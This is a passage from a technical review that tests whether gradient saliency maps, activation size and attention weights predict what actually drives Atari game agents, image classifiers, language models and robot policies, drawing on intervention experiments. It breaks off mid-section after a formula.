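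Without a planted cue, the same maps are harder to interpret. In Pong, the maps of a winning agent highlighted almost nothing except its own paddle, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a fixed series of moves that beats this particular opponent. But the agent might track the ball from its memory of earlier frames, which the blur leaves intact. Changing the opponent's behaviour would help distinguish these explanations.

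### Claims about game objects

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, looked at how often researchers ran such checks. They collected 46 saliency-based claims about agents from 11 papers in a pool of 90. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only 3 came with further experimental evidence. None of those 3 was among the 21 claims based on gradient maps.

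One of the three checks concerned a Ms. Pac-Man agent that seemed to have memorised its route. The researchers put an extra pellet next to the route, and the agent ignored it. Other claims would be hard to check. For example, one paper described a diver in the game Seaquest as "misunderstood as an enemy", and Atrey and colleagues point out that it is unclear what observation could show this to be false.

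They then tested three claims of their own on agents trained to play Breakout and Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. They used a version of the games that let them edit the state of play. An edit, such as moving the bricks in Breakout, produces a frame drawn by the game itself, whereas a blur produces a frame the game would never draw. For each edited state they made a gradient map, a blur map and an object map. To make the object map, they covered a whole object with the background colour and recorded how much the network's output changed.

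In Breakout, strong agents often knock a tunnel through the bricks so that the ball bounces around above them and scores quickly. Maps often highlight the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to recognise tunnels and aim at them. Atrey and colleagues tested this by moving the bricks sideways, since an agent that recognises tunnels should still have the tunnel highlighted after the move. The highlighting weakened when they shifted the bricks left and strengthened when they shifted them right. Moving the ball and paddle along with the bricks did not restore the original pattern, so the highlighting depended on the tunnel's position as well as its presence.

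In Amidar, the maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the agent's character, possibly because the agent used the score to keep its place in a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways and followed the agent for 1,000 steps, averaging over 50 runs. The agent earned different amounts of reward under each change, usually because it died early, but the highlighting of the score over time stayed close to what it was without the change. The table gives the correlation between the change in reward and the change in highlighting.

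| Change to the displayed score | Object map | Blur map | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | not given |
| Random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Starts at 3,000 and counts down | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

Even the highest correlation means one quantity accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the other. Atrey and colleagues write that all but one of the object-map correlations are statistically insignificant, but their own full results give p-values far below 0.05 for three of the four. Those p-values are what 1,000 independent observations would give, and successive steps of a game are not independent, so the size of the correlations is a better guide. Some of the correlation may also arise because, when an agent died, the researchers set its highlighting to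 zero for the remaining steps and froze its reward, so early deaths lowered both.

The maps correctly marked the score as important, since changing it affected how well the agent played. But they did not show which changes would do the most harm.

The last test checked an impression that the maps highlight enemies in Amidar more strongly as they approach the player. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the blur maps gave this some support, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32 between an enemy's distance from the player and its highlighting. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, and most were near zero. The object maps showed no consistent relationship in ordinary play and almost none after the moves. For the gradient maps, the table of results after the moves lists every slope, correlation and p-value as zero. A correlation of exactly zero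 would have a p-value of 1, so those entries are probably not usable.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent but do not explain it. Blur maps and object maps, which record the effects of real interventions on the frame, did no better than gradient maps, so the experiments are not evidence against gradients in particular, although people sometimes cite the paper that way. The problem was inferring "the agent aims at tunnels" from "these pixels affect the output". A network may respond to a tunnel on the left but not to one on the right, and a perfectly faithful map would then change when the tunnel moves. The experiments leave open whether a gradient predicts the effect of changing a tunnel's pixels in a given frame.

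### Rebuilding the agent's move

Chen and colleagues wanted to score saliency maps without relying on human judgement, so they tried to work out the agent's move from the map alone. In Pac-Man, their method computes an attribution for each food pellet towards each possible action, then counts one vote per pellet for the action with the highest attribution. A pellet to the west of Pac-Man should normally produce a vote for going west. Votes from closer pellets count for more, and the action with the largest weighted total is the reconstructed move. The agreement score is the share of frames on which the reconstructed move matches the agent's real choice.

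The comparison covers two methods that change the input, occlusion and SARFA, and three that use gradients. Occlusion sets a feature to zero and records the change in output. The first row of the table is for a simplified Pac-Man whose input is a grid of zeros and ones, and the other rows are for Atari games with image input.

| Game | Occlusion | SARFA | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
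|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man (grid) | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Space Invaders | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Breakout | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.27 |

The grid version gives the cleanest comparison. A pellet is a 1 and an empty square is a 0, so occluding a pellet changes its input by exactly 1, and the plain gradient is already a first-order estimate of the effect. The gradient scored 0.27, compared with 0.25 for guessing at random among the network's four actions. Differences in scale between inputs cannot explain this low score.

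This suggests that the linear estimate is poor for many pellets, but it doesn't show how poor. Each pellet's vote goes only to its top action, so a small error can change the vote when two actions are nearly tied. Saturation could be a cause, but then integrated gradients should have helped, and they scored only 0.29. The baseline for integrated gradients was an empty grid without even Pac-Man, which Chen and colleagues concede is not a meaningful game state.

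In Space Invaders and Breakout, the gap between the plain gradient and occlusion mostly disappears. Chen and colleagues also tried a version that counts all objects within a certain distance equally and picks the distance that gives the best agreement. With that version, the plain gradient scored 0.38 against occlusion's 0.34 in Space Invaders and 0.44 against 0.46 in Breakout. On the grid, it scored only 0.28 against 0.66. No method matched the agent's move on even half of the frames in the image games, so these small differences are weak evidence of which map is more faithful.

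Agreement is also an indirect measure, because removing a pellet could change the network's output a lot even if the pellet isn't in the direction the agent goes. A simpler check in the same paper comes closer to the direct test. Chen and colleagues altered all the features at a given distance from Pac-Man across 6,000 states and counted how often the agent's chosen action changed. Altering distant features rarely changed the action, yet some of the attribution maps gave distant food or ghosts very high scores. The paper shows this mismatch with example maps and does not compute a correlation.

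### Maps that exposed fragile agents

Some studies used gradients to find faults in agents, with more success. Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, trained several agents on Breakout and Seaquest, a submarine game. One Seaquest agent got a high score by staying at a fixed depth and shooting left or right at whatever appeared there. The agent's saliency map had high values around a fish at that depth and hardly any around two others elsewhere. They inferred that the agent had memorised a routine and would cope badly if the fish began to arrive from other directions.

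The Seaquest map came from guided backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero at each layer on the way back through the network. The result is not the derivative of the output, so even in principle it does not predict the effect of a small change. Rosynski and colleagues found plain gradients too noisy to be much use for debugging. Earlier work on image classifiers had suggested that guided backpropagation mostly traces edges, whatever the network has learned. The map is some evidence against that for this agent, since an edge detector would have marked all three fish. But the paper does not report moving the fish to see whether the agent fails.

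Its debugging results are easier to verify. One agent scored more than 3,000 points in Seaquest although part of its network was faulty. The maps for the part that estimates a situation's value were strong but chaotic, which led the researchers to two programming errors, a wrongly linked layer and a mistake in how two parts of the network merged. In another agent, the gradient disappeared at a set of recurrent layers, and the agent began to learn once the researchers replaced them. Training uses gradients, so a missing gradient is direct evidence of a training fault and requires no assumption about what the agent looks at.

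In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) provide the most thorough link between saliency maps and interventions on an agent's view. They sum the saliency over each object's pixels, such as those of the ball or the bricks, average over 50 frames, and track each object's share during training. They compute saliency mainly with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards and divides it at each layer among the units below, keeping the total the same.

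In Breakout, they trained ten agents with each of four learning algorithms. Two of the algorithms, DQN and QR-DQN, learn to estimate the value of each action and reuse past experience stored in a replay buffer. The other two, A2C and PPO, adjust the policy directly from new experience. By the end of training, the bricks accounted for about 60% of the saliency in the DQN and QR-DQN agents and about 20% in the A2C and PPO agents, although QR-DQN, A2C and PPO all scored about 400.

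Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks and let the agents play on. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall, which had little saliency, had no measurable effect on any agent. So the saliency maps correctly indicated which agents would depend on how the bricks looked.

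Agents trained with different algorithms differ in many ways, one of which could have caused both the saliency and the fragility. A further experiment partly addresses this by varying only the replay buffer size. Larger buffers raised the bricks' share from about 25% to about 60%, and DQN agents with smaller buffers withstood the recolouring better. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and each setting had only three agents.

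The researchers repeated the saliency measurements with plain gradients, SmoothGrad and blur maps, using five agents per algorithm. All three methods again gave the bricks a large share of the saliency in DQN and QR-DQN agents. SmoothGrad also inflated the bricks' share for PPO and A2C, perhaps because its noise spread saliency from the ball and the score display onto the bricks.

In a Pong variant with two balls, all four kinds of map agreed on which ball had more saliency under each reward scheme. When agents could reach only one of the two balls, they usually went for the one with more saliency. The methods agreed less in a task where a simulated arm presses buttons. With relevance propagation, agents trained on moving buttons had significantly more saliency on the buttons than agents trained on fixed ones. Plain gradients showed a difference in the same direction, but the statistical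 test was inconclusive.

This is good evidence that gradient maps can carry useful information about an agent, but only for whole objects, averaged over many frames. Summing over hundreds of pixels removes much of the noise that makes a single map hard to use. In the Pong variants, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and blur maps all put more than 60% of their saliency on the background, which the object shares exclude. The gradient and blur maps also describe the network's last hidden layer rather than its choice of action, so a pixel could score highly without affecting any move.

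### Training a policy so that its gradients match

In *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability*, Xing, Nagata and colleagues (2022) changed the policy instead. They wanted maps as clear as blur maps that could be computed as quickly as gradient maps. In a driving simulator that supplied a new image every 0.05 seconds, a blur map took 0.97 seconds and a gradient map took 0.0021 seconds.

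They start with a trained policy, the teacher, and compute its blur maps for a sample of frames. A second network, the student, then learns to choose actions as the teacher does, a process called policy distillation. At the same time, training penalises the student for having gradients at pixels where blurring hardly affects the teacher. For each frame, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[P_i\le\lambda]\,G_i+\alpha\,D_{KL}(\pi_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{student}}).$$

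$P_i$ is the teacher's blur score at pixel $i$, and $G_i$ is the size of the student's gradient there. Each is divided by its own largest value on the frame. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the blur score is at most $\lambda$, which Xing and colleagues set to 0.1, and 0 otherwise. The second term grows as the student's action probabilities move away from the teacher's, and $\alpha$ sets its weight.

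The penalty only reduces gradients at pixels with low blur scores. Suppose three pixels have blur scores of 1, 0.4 and 0.05 and gradient sizes of 0.3, 1 and 0.6. The loss pushes down the third gradient but leaves the first two alone, even though the first pixel has a higher blur score than the second and a smaller gradient. A student can therefore reach zero penalty while its gradients rank the important pixels in the wrong order.

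There is also a mismatch between the outputs behind the two maps. The blur score measures how much the whole set of action probabilities changes. The gradient score is the absolute value of

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,\frac{\partial \pi(a)}{\partial x_i}=\frac12\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\sum_a \pi(a)^2,$$

which measures how quickly the policy becomes more or less concentrated on a few actions. If two actions are equally likely, this is zero for every pixel, even one that would immediately tip the choice from left to right.

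Xing and colleagues tested the result on a small grid game in which a red agent must fetch a green object. They assumed that the agent and the green object matter and that empty squares do not. They left out the walls and the two decoy objects because their role was uncertain. They measured how well each saliency map separated the agent and green object from the empty squares, with 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance. The teacher's plain gradients scored 0.840, its blur maps 0.989 and the student's plain gradients 0.997. On average, the empty squares of a frame had a total saliency of 278 in the teacher's gradient map and 0 in the student's. The student played about as well as the teacher.

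These scores compare the maps with an assumption about the game, not with measured effects, and the paper gives no correlation between gradients and blur effects for either network. The paper does show that the teacher and the student have very different gradients even though they behave almost identically on the frames they see in play. A policy's gradients therefore depend on how the network responds to slightly different frames, and ordinary training does little to constrain those responses.

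The teacher's gradients on empty squares may not be errors, either. Networks can be sensitive to tiny changes that no blur would produce. Xing and colleagues attacked both policies with small, deliberately chosen pixel changes, and the teacher's performance fell much further. This is consistent with the teacher being sensitive at those pixels. The evidence is not conclusive, because the attacks use gradients to choose their changes and training had flattened the student's gradients. Distillation without the gradient penalty improved robustness only slightly.

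Someone who can retrain an agent can use the method to quickly produce maps that look like blur maps. However, those maps describe the student, so an investigator who wants to know why the original agent made a move still has to test the original.

### Gradients through the game

Gradients can also fail to predict causal effects outside the policy, between the agent's action and the next frame. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) rebuilds the Atari 2600 console so that a backward pass can run through it. The rebuilt versions match a standard emulator exactly, in memory and on screen, for all 64 games tested. Because every part of the console is known, a gradient can be checked against the real wiring.

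In Space Invaders, pushing the joystick right moves the player's cannon. But the plain gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick is zero everywhere, because the console stores the cannon's column as a whole number and a tiny push does not change it. A map based on this gradient would show no effect of the joystick on the screen.

Maier and colleagues avoid this problem with a surrogate gradient. The console still computes the exact frame, but the backward pass treats the cannon's position as if it could vary smoothly. The resulting map lies entirely on the cannon. For moving the cannon to the right, the surrogate gradient is +35.7 for the right joystick direction, −35.7 for left, and 0 for up and down.

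The experiment covers the console, not a trained agent, and does not rank explanation methods. Connecting a policy to such a console would let researchers follow a gradient from one frame through the agent's action to the next frame. They would still need another surrogate for the greedy choice of action, which also has no useful gradient.

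## Are the most active units the ones a network depends on?

Setting a hidden unit to zero changes its value by the size of its activation, so the change is larger for a highly active unit than for a less active one. As in the earlier two-unit network, the effect on the output also depends on the unit's outgoing weight, so ranking by activation is reliable only if those weights are about equal. If the weight is negative, a very active unit lowers the output. The most direct tests of this ranking use image classifiers and language models.

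### Ranking filters in an image classifier

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, compared four scores on Inception, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Their units were filters, each of which looks for one visual feature all over the image. The first two scores were activation and gradient times activation. A third, internal influence, averages the gradient with respect to the unit as the input goes from a black image to the actual one. The fourth, conductance, also takes account of how the unit's own activation $y$ changes along the way:

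$$\mathrm{Cond}(y)=\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha .$$

Conductance is the part of an integrated-gradients attribution that passes through the unit, and the conductances in one layer satisfy completeness.

For each of 100 images and each score, the researchers took the ten highest-scoring filters, removed them one at a time, and recorded the drop in the raw score of the predicted class. They then computed the Pearson correlation between the filters' scores and the drops.

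| Score | Correlation with the drop |
|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 |
| Conductance | 0.79 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 |

Among an image's ten most active filters, then, activation barely predicted which removals would do the most damage. One likely reason is that these filters' activations are never negative, even though some of the filters count against the predicted class and removing them raises its score.

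Each of the four correlations was computed on a different set of filters, the top ten by the score being tested. They do not show how well activation would rank all 5,484 filters. Activation might do better there, since removing a filter with zero activation has no effect. Dhamdhere and colleagues also warn that the test favours gradient times activation, which itself estimates the effect of zeroing one unit.

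In another test, they trained small classifiers on a few filters chosen by each score, and activation again came last. With five filters, average accuracy was 69% for conductance, 57% for gradient times activation and 47% for activation. With twenty, it was 88%, 84% and 60%. This test measures how much information the filters carry about the class, which can differ from how much the original network uses them.

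### One unit across many inputs

Researchers also use activation to choose inputs, often collecting the images that activate a unit most to find out what it detects. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) tested how much of a unit's effect those images account for. They zeroed each channel of the image classifier ResNet-50 in turn and measured how much accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 images.

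| Images that activate the channel most | Share of the channel's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% |

A channel's average effect on the 100 images that activated it most (the top 0.2%) was about 7.6 times its average effect across all images, so high activation is a useful sign that the channel matters for an image. But those 100 images accounted for only 1.5% of the channel's total effect. The effect was spread more evenly in early layers, where the top 10% of images accounted for 12% of it, compared with 39% in the last group of layers.

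One channel in those last layers responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. Someone who looked only at the images that activate it most would miss the dogs. Similarly, the frames that most activate a unit in a game agent may be a small and unusual part of the play that the unit affects.

### Massive activations

Some transformers have a few activations thousands of times larger than the rest. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) call an activation massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In the language model LLaMA2-7B, the largest is about 2,600 and the median about 0.2. For a short sentence, at most four of the roughly 40,000 activations in a layer's output are massive. They are always in the same two dimensions, at the first word and at the first full stop or line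 break. Their size also varies little between texts; the largest averages 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141.

The researchers replaced these activations with fixed values at the layer where they first appear and let the later layers run as usual. Perplexity in the table measures how poorly the model predicts text, so lower is better. Accuracy is the average over five question-answering and reasoning tests.

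| Change to LLaMA2-7B | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Massive activations set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| Massive activations set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |

Like the constant unit in the earlier example, these activations act as fixed biases. The model depends on them, but they do not explain why its predictions differ between sentences.

As a control, Sun, Chen and colleagues zeroed the same number of median-sized activations and found no harm. But zeroing a median-sized activation changes it by only about 0.2, while zeroing one of the largest changes it by up to 2,600. The mean replacement is a better test of whether a large change is harmful in itself. It typically changes the largest activation by about 140, or 700 times the median, without doing damage.

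Normalisation explains why. Before each block of layers, the model rescales the vector $h$ for each token (a word or part of a word) to a fixed length:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)=\sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert},$$

where $d$ is the number of entries. Suppose a vector has 4,096 entries, of which two are 2,500 and −1,500 and the others all have size 0.2.

| Change | Large entries after rescaling | Size of the others after rescaling |
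|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9 and −32.9 | 0.0044 |
| Large entries reduced by 10% | 54.9 and −32.9 | 0.0049 |
| Large entries set to zero | 0 and 0 | 1.0 |

Reducing both large entries by a tenth changes almost nothing, while zeroing them makes every other entry more than 200 times larger. A gradient would not reveal this, because a linear extrapolation from the original point predicts that zeroing the large entries leaves their rescaled values unchanged and only doubles the others, to 0.0088. Gradient times activation can therefore be tiny for the pair even though the model cannot work without them.

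In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced these massive activations to one or two early blocks. Late blocks cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. In the seven models they checked, more than 98% of the vocabulary triggered massive activations when placed first in the text. The first token can attend only to itself, so the early attention layers treat it the same way regardless of what follows. After rescaling, its vector is nearly the same for every text. Many attention heads put much of their weight on this token, a pattern known as an attention sink.

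### The same size, different damage

In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the replacement test on more models. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Model | No change | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
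| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

All of these models have activations that meet the definition of massive, but the effect of zeroing them ranges from no harm to complete failure. Within the Gemma-3 family, zeroing them raised perplexity from 6.88 to 172 in Gemma-3-4B but only from 5.49 to 5.52 in Gemma-3-12B. Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models would fail. The damage tended to be worse where the activations rose sharply in the first few layers and fell sharply in the last few, but there were exceptions.

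In GPT-2, the measured effect of disrupting the largest activations depends on the intervention. In their experiment, zeroing the massive activations at one layer raised perplexity only from 30.42 to 30.57. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) clamped GPT-2's three largest dimensions to a fixed value after every layer, across the whole text. This raised the model's loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, from 3.8 to 8.3, while clamping random dimensions added at most 0.18. The two interventions may differ partly because later layers can rebuild a value removed only once. Clamping across the whole text also changes the dimensions at ordinary words, where they may carry information about the text.

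The same clamping raised the loss of Llama-3-8B from 3.2 to 14.1, which is worse than the 11.8 that uniform guessing among its 128,256 tokens would give. Attention to the first token fell from 0.675 to 0.049 in this model but barely changed in GPT-2, so the damage to GPT-2 must have come about in some other way. The experiment used only eight text sequences, but *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) also found that removing the source of the massive activations in LLaMA3 8B eliminated its attention sinks.

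These experiments show what a trained network relies on, but a network trained differently might not need the same activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different settings. Their standard model had a largest activation of 3,818 and a perplexity of 10.1. Without weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, the largest activation was 12,275 and the perplexity was 10.4. With a different arrangement of normalisation layers, the figures were 92 and 10.0.

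Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, make the same point about class selectivity. A class-selective unit responds much more strongly to one class of image than to others, which can make it look important. They added a training penalty that cut average selectivity in one image classifier by a factor of about 2.5 without reducing its accuracy. They also warn that single-unit ablation can mislead when units are redundant.

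### Distance from a unit's usual value

Zero is a reasonable replacement for a unit's value if that value is normally near zero. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, found that most units in the outputs of attention heads are normally near zero, but a minority have other usual values, and some have two. They replaced the values of a random half of the attention-head units in the language model Mistral 7B and measured how often it still predicted the next token correctly.

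| Replacement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.1% |
| Each unit's most common value | 51.3% |
| Mean | 49.7% |
| Zero | 48.0% |
| Values from random characters | 27.0% |
| Values from generated text | 17.9% |

Replacement values taken from another text remove information and also add signals that do not belong to the current text. In the image model tested, using the most common value, the mean or zero as the replacement gave nearly the same results.

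This suggests ranking units by how far they are from their usual value rather than by raw activation. The two rankings are similar for units that are usually near zero but very different for massive activations, where a value of 2,600 may be normal. Distance from the usual value still doesn't account for what later layers do with the change.

### Comparing features of the same size

If two units have similar activations, any difference in their effects must come from something other than activation. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison using sparse autoencoders in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a dictionary of thousands. Each feature's activation sets how much of its direction goes into the sum.

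The researchers studied features that respond to a single token. They removed each one by subtracting its direction multiplied by its activation, and recorded the change in the model's logit for that token. For comparison, they removed random features at the same positions in the text, choosing ones whose average activation was within a factor of two of the original feature's.

The 7,200 comparisons in the language model Gemma-2-2B covered two kinds of autoencoder. The effect size is a rank-biserial correlation, which is 0 if neither kind of feature tends to do more damage and 1 if the single-token feature always does. It was 0.56 for one kind of autoencoder and 0.70 for the other. It was 0.27 to 0.43 among the quarter of features with the lowest activations, and 0.69 to 0.83 among the quarter with the highest. Single-token features tended to do more damage even among the least active features,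 and the difference grew with activation, so activation size alone does not explain it.

However, the choice of output favours the single-token features. A feature that responds to the word "Manhattan" should affect the logit for "Manhattan", while a random feature has no particular connection to that word. The random features had a median effect of only −0.00006 on the logit, but they may have had larger effects on the logits for other words. The experiment shows that features of equal size can have very different effects on a chosen output, but not that single-token features matter more to the model overall.

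A further control used features whose directions were as close as possible to the vector that represents the token at the model's input. In layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, removing a single-token feature lowered the logit by 0.475 on average, while removing one of these controls lowered it by 0.035. In layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, the drops were 1.908 and 1.318, so removing a feature that pointed in a partly similar direction lowered the logit more than two-thirds as much.

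The effect also depends on which autoencoder supplies the feature. For the token "al" in layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, removing one autoencoder's feature lowered the logit by 0.38, while removing the other's lowered it by 2.72. Cho and colleagues therefore recommend repeating causal tests whenever researchers switch autoencoders.

### Inactive neurons in reinforcement learning

Work on game agents and simulated robots has mostly used activation to find the units that matter least. During training, a growing number of an agent's neurons can become almost silent, or dormant. A method called ReDo gives each neuron $i$ in a layer of $H$ neurons the score

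$$S_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,|h_i|}{\frac1H\sum_k \mathbb{E}\,|h_k|},$$

which is its average activation relative to the layer's. If the score is below a threshold, ReDo gives the neuron new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that it can start learning again.

*The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested what dormant neurons contribute by pruning them every 200,000 steps while agents learned to control simulated bodies. Performance did not suffer, which supports using very low activation to find neurons an agent can do without. Dormant neurons compensating for one another is also unlikely to explain the result, because the pruning removed whole groups of them.

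In *Measure gradients, not activations!*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that low activation is a less reliable sign in newer networks. Normalisation layers rescale activations, and networks with several branches mix the outputs of different neurons. With some activation functions, a neuron near zero can still be useful. Their measure, GraMa, keeps ReDo's formula but replaces $|h_i|$ with $|\partial L/\partial h_i|$, the size of the training loss's gradient with respect to the neuron. When they trained a simulated dog to walk, ReDo reset many neurons that had large gradients and missed many that had small ones. Resetting neurons by GraMa instead gave higher returns on all four dog and humanoid tasks in their main comparison.

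GraMa measures a neuron's capacity to learn, not its influence on the current action. Suppose a neuron with activation 2 and outgoing weight 3 adds 6 to an estimated return of $Q=10$, and the loss is $(Q-\text{target})^2$. The gradient with respect to the neuron is $2(Q-\text{target})\times 3$. If the target is also 10, the gradient is zero, although removing the neuron would cut the estimate to 4. If the activation is 0 and the target is still 10, the estimate is 4 and the gradient is −36, although removing the neuron would change nothing.

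In simple ReLU networks, activation and gradient magnitude agree about neurons that output zero on every input. A ReLU outputs zero for any negative input and has zero gradient there, so these neurons' incoming weights receive no gradient. Liu and colleagues prove this agreement only for neurons whose activation is exactly zero. Slightly active neurons can still rank differently on the two measures.

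While an agent learned the dog-walking task, they also pruned the neurons that each measure flagged as inactive. Pruning the neurons flagged by GraMa hurt performance less. So in this network, a small loss gradient identified dispensable neurons better than a small activation did. But pruning during training affects both the agent's current behavior and its later learning, and the test removes neurons in groups. Finding out whether the most active neurons drive a particular action would require removing them one at a time from a fully trained agent and measuring the change in the action's logit margin.

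## Do attention and activation size show what drives a robot policy?

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy built on a network that already handles images and text. It takes in camera images, a written instruction and often the robot's joint positions, and outputs motor commands. A typical command has seven numbers: three for moving the gripper, three for turning it and one for opening or closing it.

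Most of the models in this section have two parts. A large transformer, the backbone, processes image patches and words as vectors called tokens. A smaller network, the action module, reads the backbone's activations and produces a short sequence of commands, usually by starting from random noise and refining it in several steps. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, NVIDIA's GR00T, CogACT, SmolVLA, MolmoBot and MolmoAct2 have this design. OpenVLA has no separate action module and produces its commands token by token, as a language model produces text.

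These commands are mostly continuous, so there is usually no greedy choice or logit margin. Researchers instead measure how far an intervention shifts the planned movement, or they let the robot make complete attempts at the task, called rollouts, and count successes. Many of the success rates below come from LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tasks in four groups: Spatial, Object, Goal and Long.

### Attention over the camera image

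Processing hundreds of image tokens makes a VLA slow, so engineers often discard the ones that receive little attention. The usual score for token $j$ is the total attention it receives from every token $i$, $S_j=\sum_i A_{ij}$. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this rule on CogACT in *Beyond Attention Magnitude* by keeping only 45 of its 256 image tokens. One version kept the 45 highest-scoring tokens, while the other skipped the top of the ranking and kept 45 from further down.

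When the robot had to open or close a drawer, the version without the most-attended tokens succeeded 77.3% of the time, more often than both the version that kept them and the full model, which succeeded 72.7% of the time. When the robot had to move one object near another, the version that kept the most-attended tokens did better, succeeding 80.0% of the time compared with 73.8% for the version without them and 83.8% for the full model.

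Both versions discard 211 tokens, so the comparison shows which 45 work better on their own, not what happens when only the highest-scoring tokens are removed. The score also counts attention from other image patches, which may have little to do with the commands. Attention was not a bad guide on average. FastV, which prunes by attention alone, kept 56 tokens and averaged 74.1% over four tasks, slightly above the full model's 72.7%.

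Liu and colleagues propose checking how much the ranking of tokens changes from one layer to the next. Attention was less trustworthy when the ranking stayed fixed. Switching to evenly sampled tokens in those cases raised the four-task average to 78.1%. The gain did not carry over to OpenVLA, where the method scored 28.3% in the same kind of test, compared with 34.3% for the full model.

In *RetoVLA*, Koo, Cho and colleagues (2025) found heavily attended tokens that do affect the action. They added two register tokens to SmolVLA. These tokens summarise the whole image instead of a single patch. A gate between 0 and 1 multiplies the registers' keys and values before the action module reads them. Changing the gate changed the predicted commands, and replacing the registers with random noise lowered the success rate.

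With the registers, average success on seven real-robot tasks rose from 50.3% to 67.4%, but the gain on the four LIBERO groups was at most one percentage point. These figures compare two separately trained models, so they show that registers can help a policy, but not that attention weight measures how much they help. The registers received heavy attention in both failed and successful attempts. The experiments also did not include an equal change to tokens that received little attention, and such a change might have moved the commands just as far.

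Setting the gate to zero does not cleanly remove a register either. The register's key becomes zero, so its match with any query is zero, but the softmax still gives it some weight. The register therefore takes attention away from the image patches while adding nothing.

In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) mapped attention in π0.5 and OpenVLA and also painted over parts of the image with the background colour. On the Long tasks, about 60% of each model's action-token attention to the image fell on the robot and the relevant objects. The most-attended tenth of patches overlapped the objects only slightly, and by a similar amount in both models. But painting over regions affected the two models differently, on average over the four groups.

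| Region painted over | Fall in π0.5's success | Fall in OpenVLA's success |
|---|---|---|
| Target object | 76 points | 48 points |
| Whole robot | 56 points | 69 points |

These attention measures barely indicated that π0.5 depends more on seeing the object and OpenVLA more on seeing the robot. The effect of hiding the gripper also depended on the colour used to cover it. Covering it with the background colour lowered π0.5's success by 53 points, while a black patch, which can leave the gripper's outline visible, lowered it by 7.

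### How far does the instruction control the action?

An attention weight is only part of what a token contributes, because the head multiplies it by a value vector that may be long or short. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, took this into account. They added up everything that token $j$ sends to action token $i$ over all layers $\ell$ and heads $h$, then converted the length of the total into a share:

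$$e_{ij}=\sum_{\ell,h}A^{\ell}_{hij}\,v^{\ell}_{hj}W^{O,\ell}_h,\qquad s_{ij}=\frac{\lVert e_{ij}\rVert}{\sum_{j'}\lVert e_{ij'}\rVert}.$$

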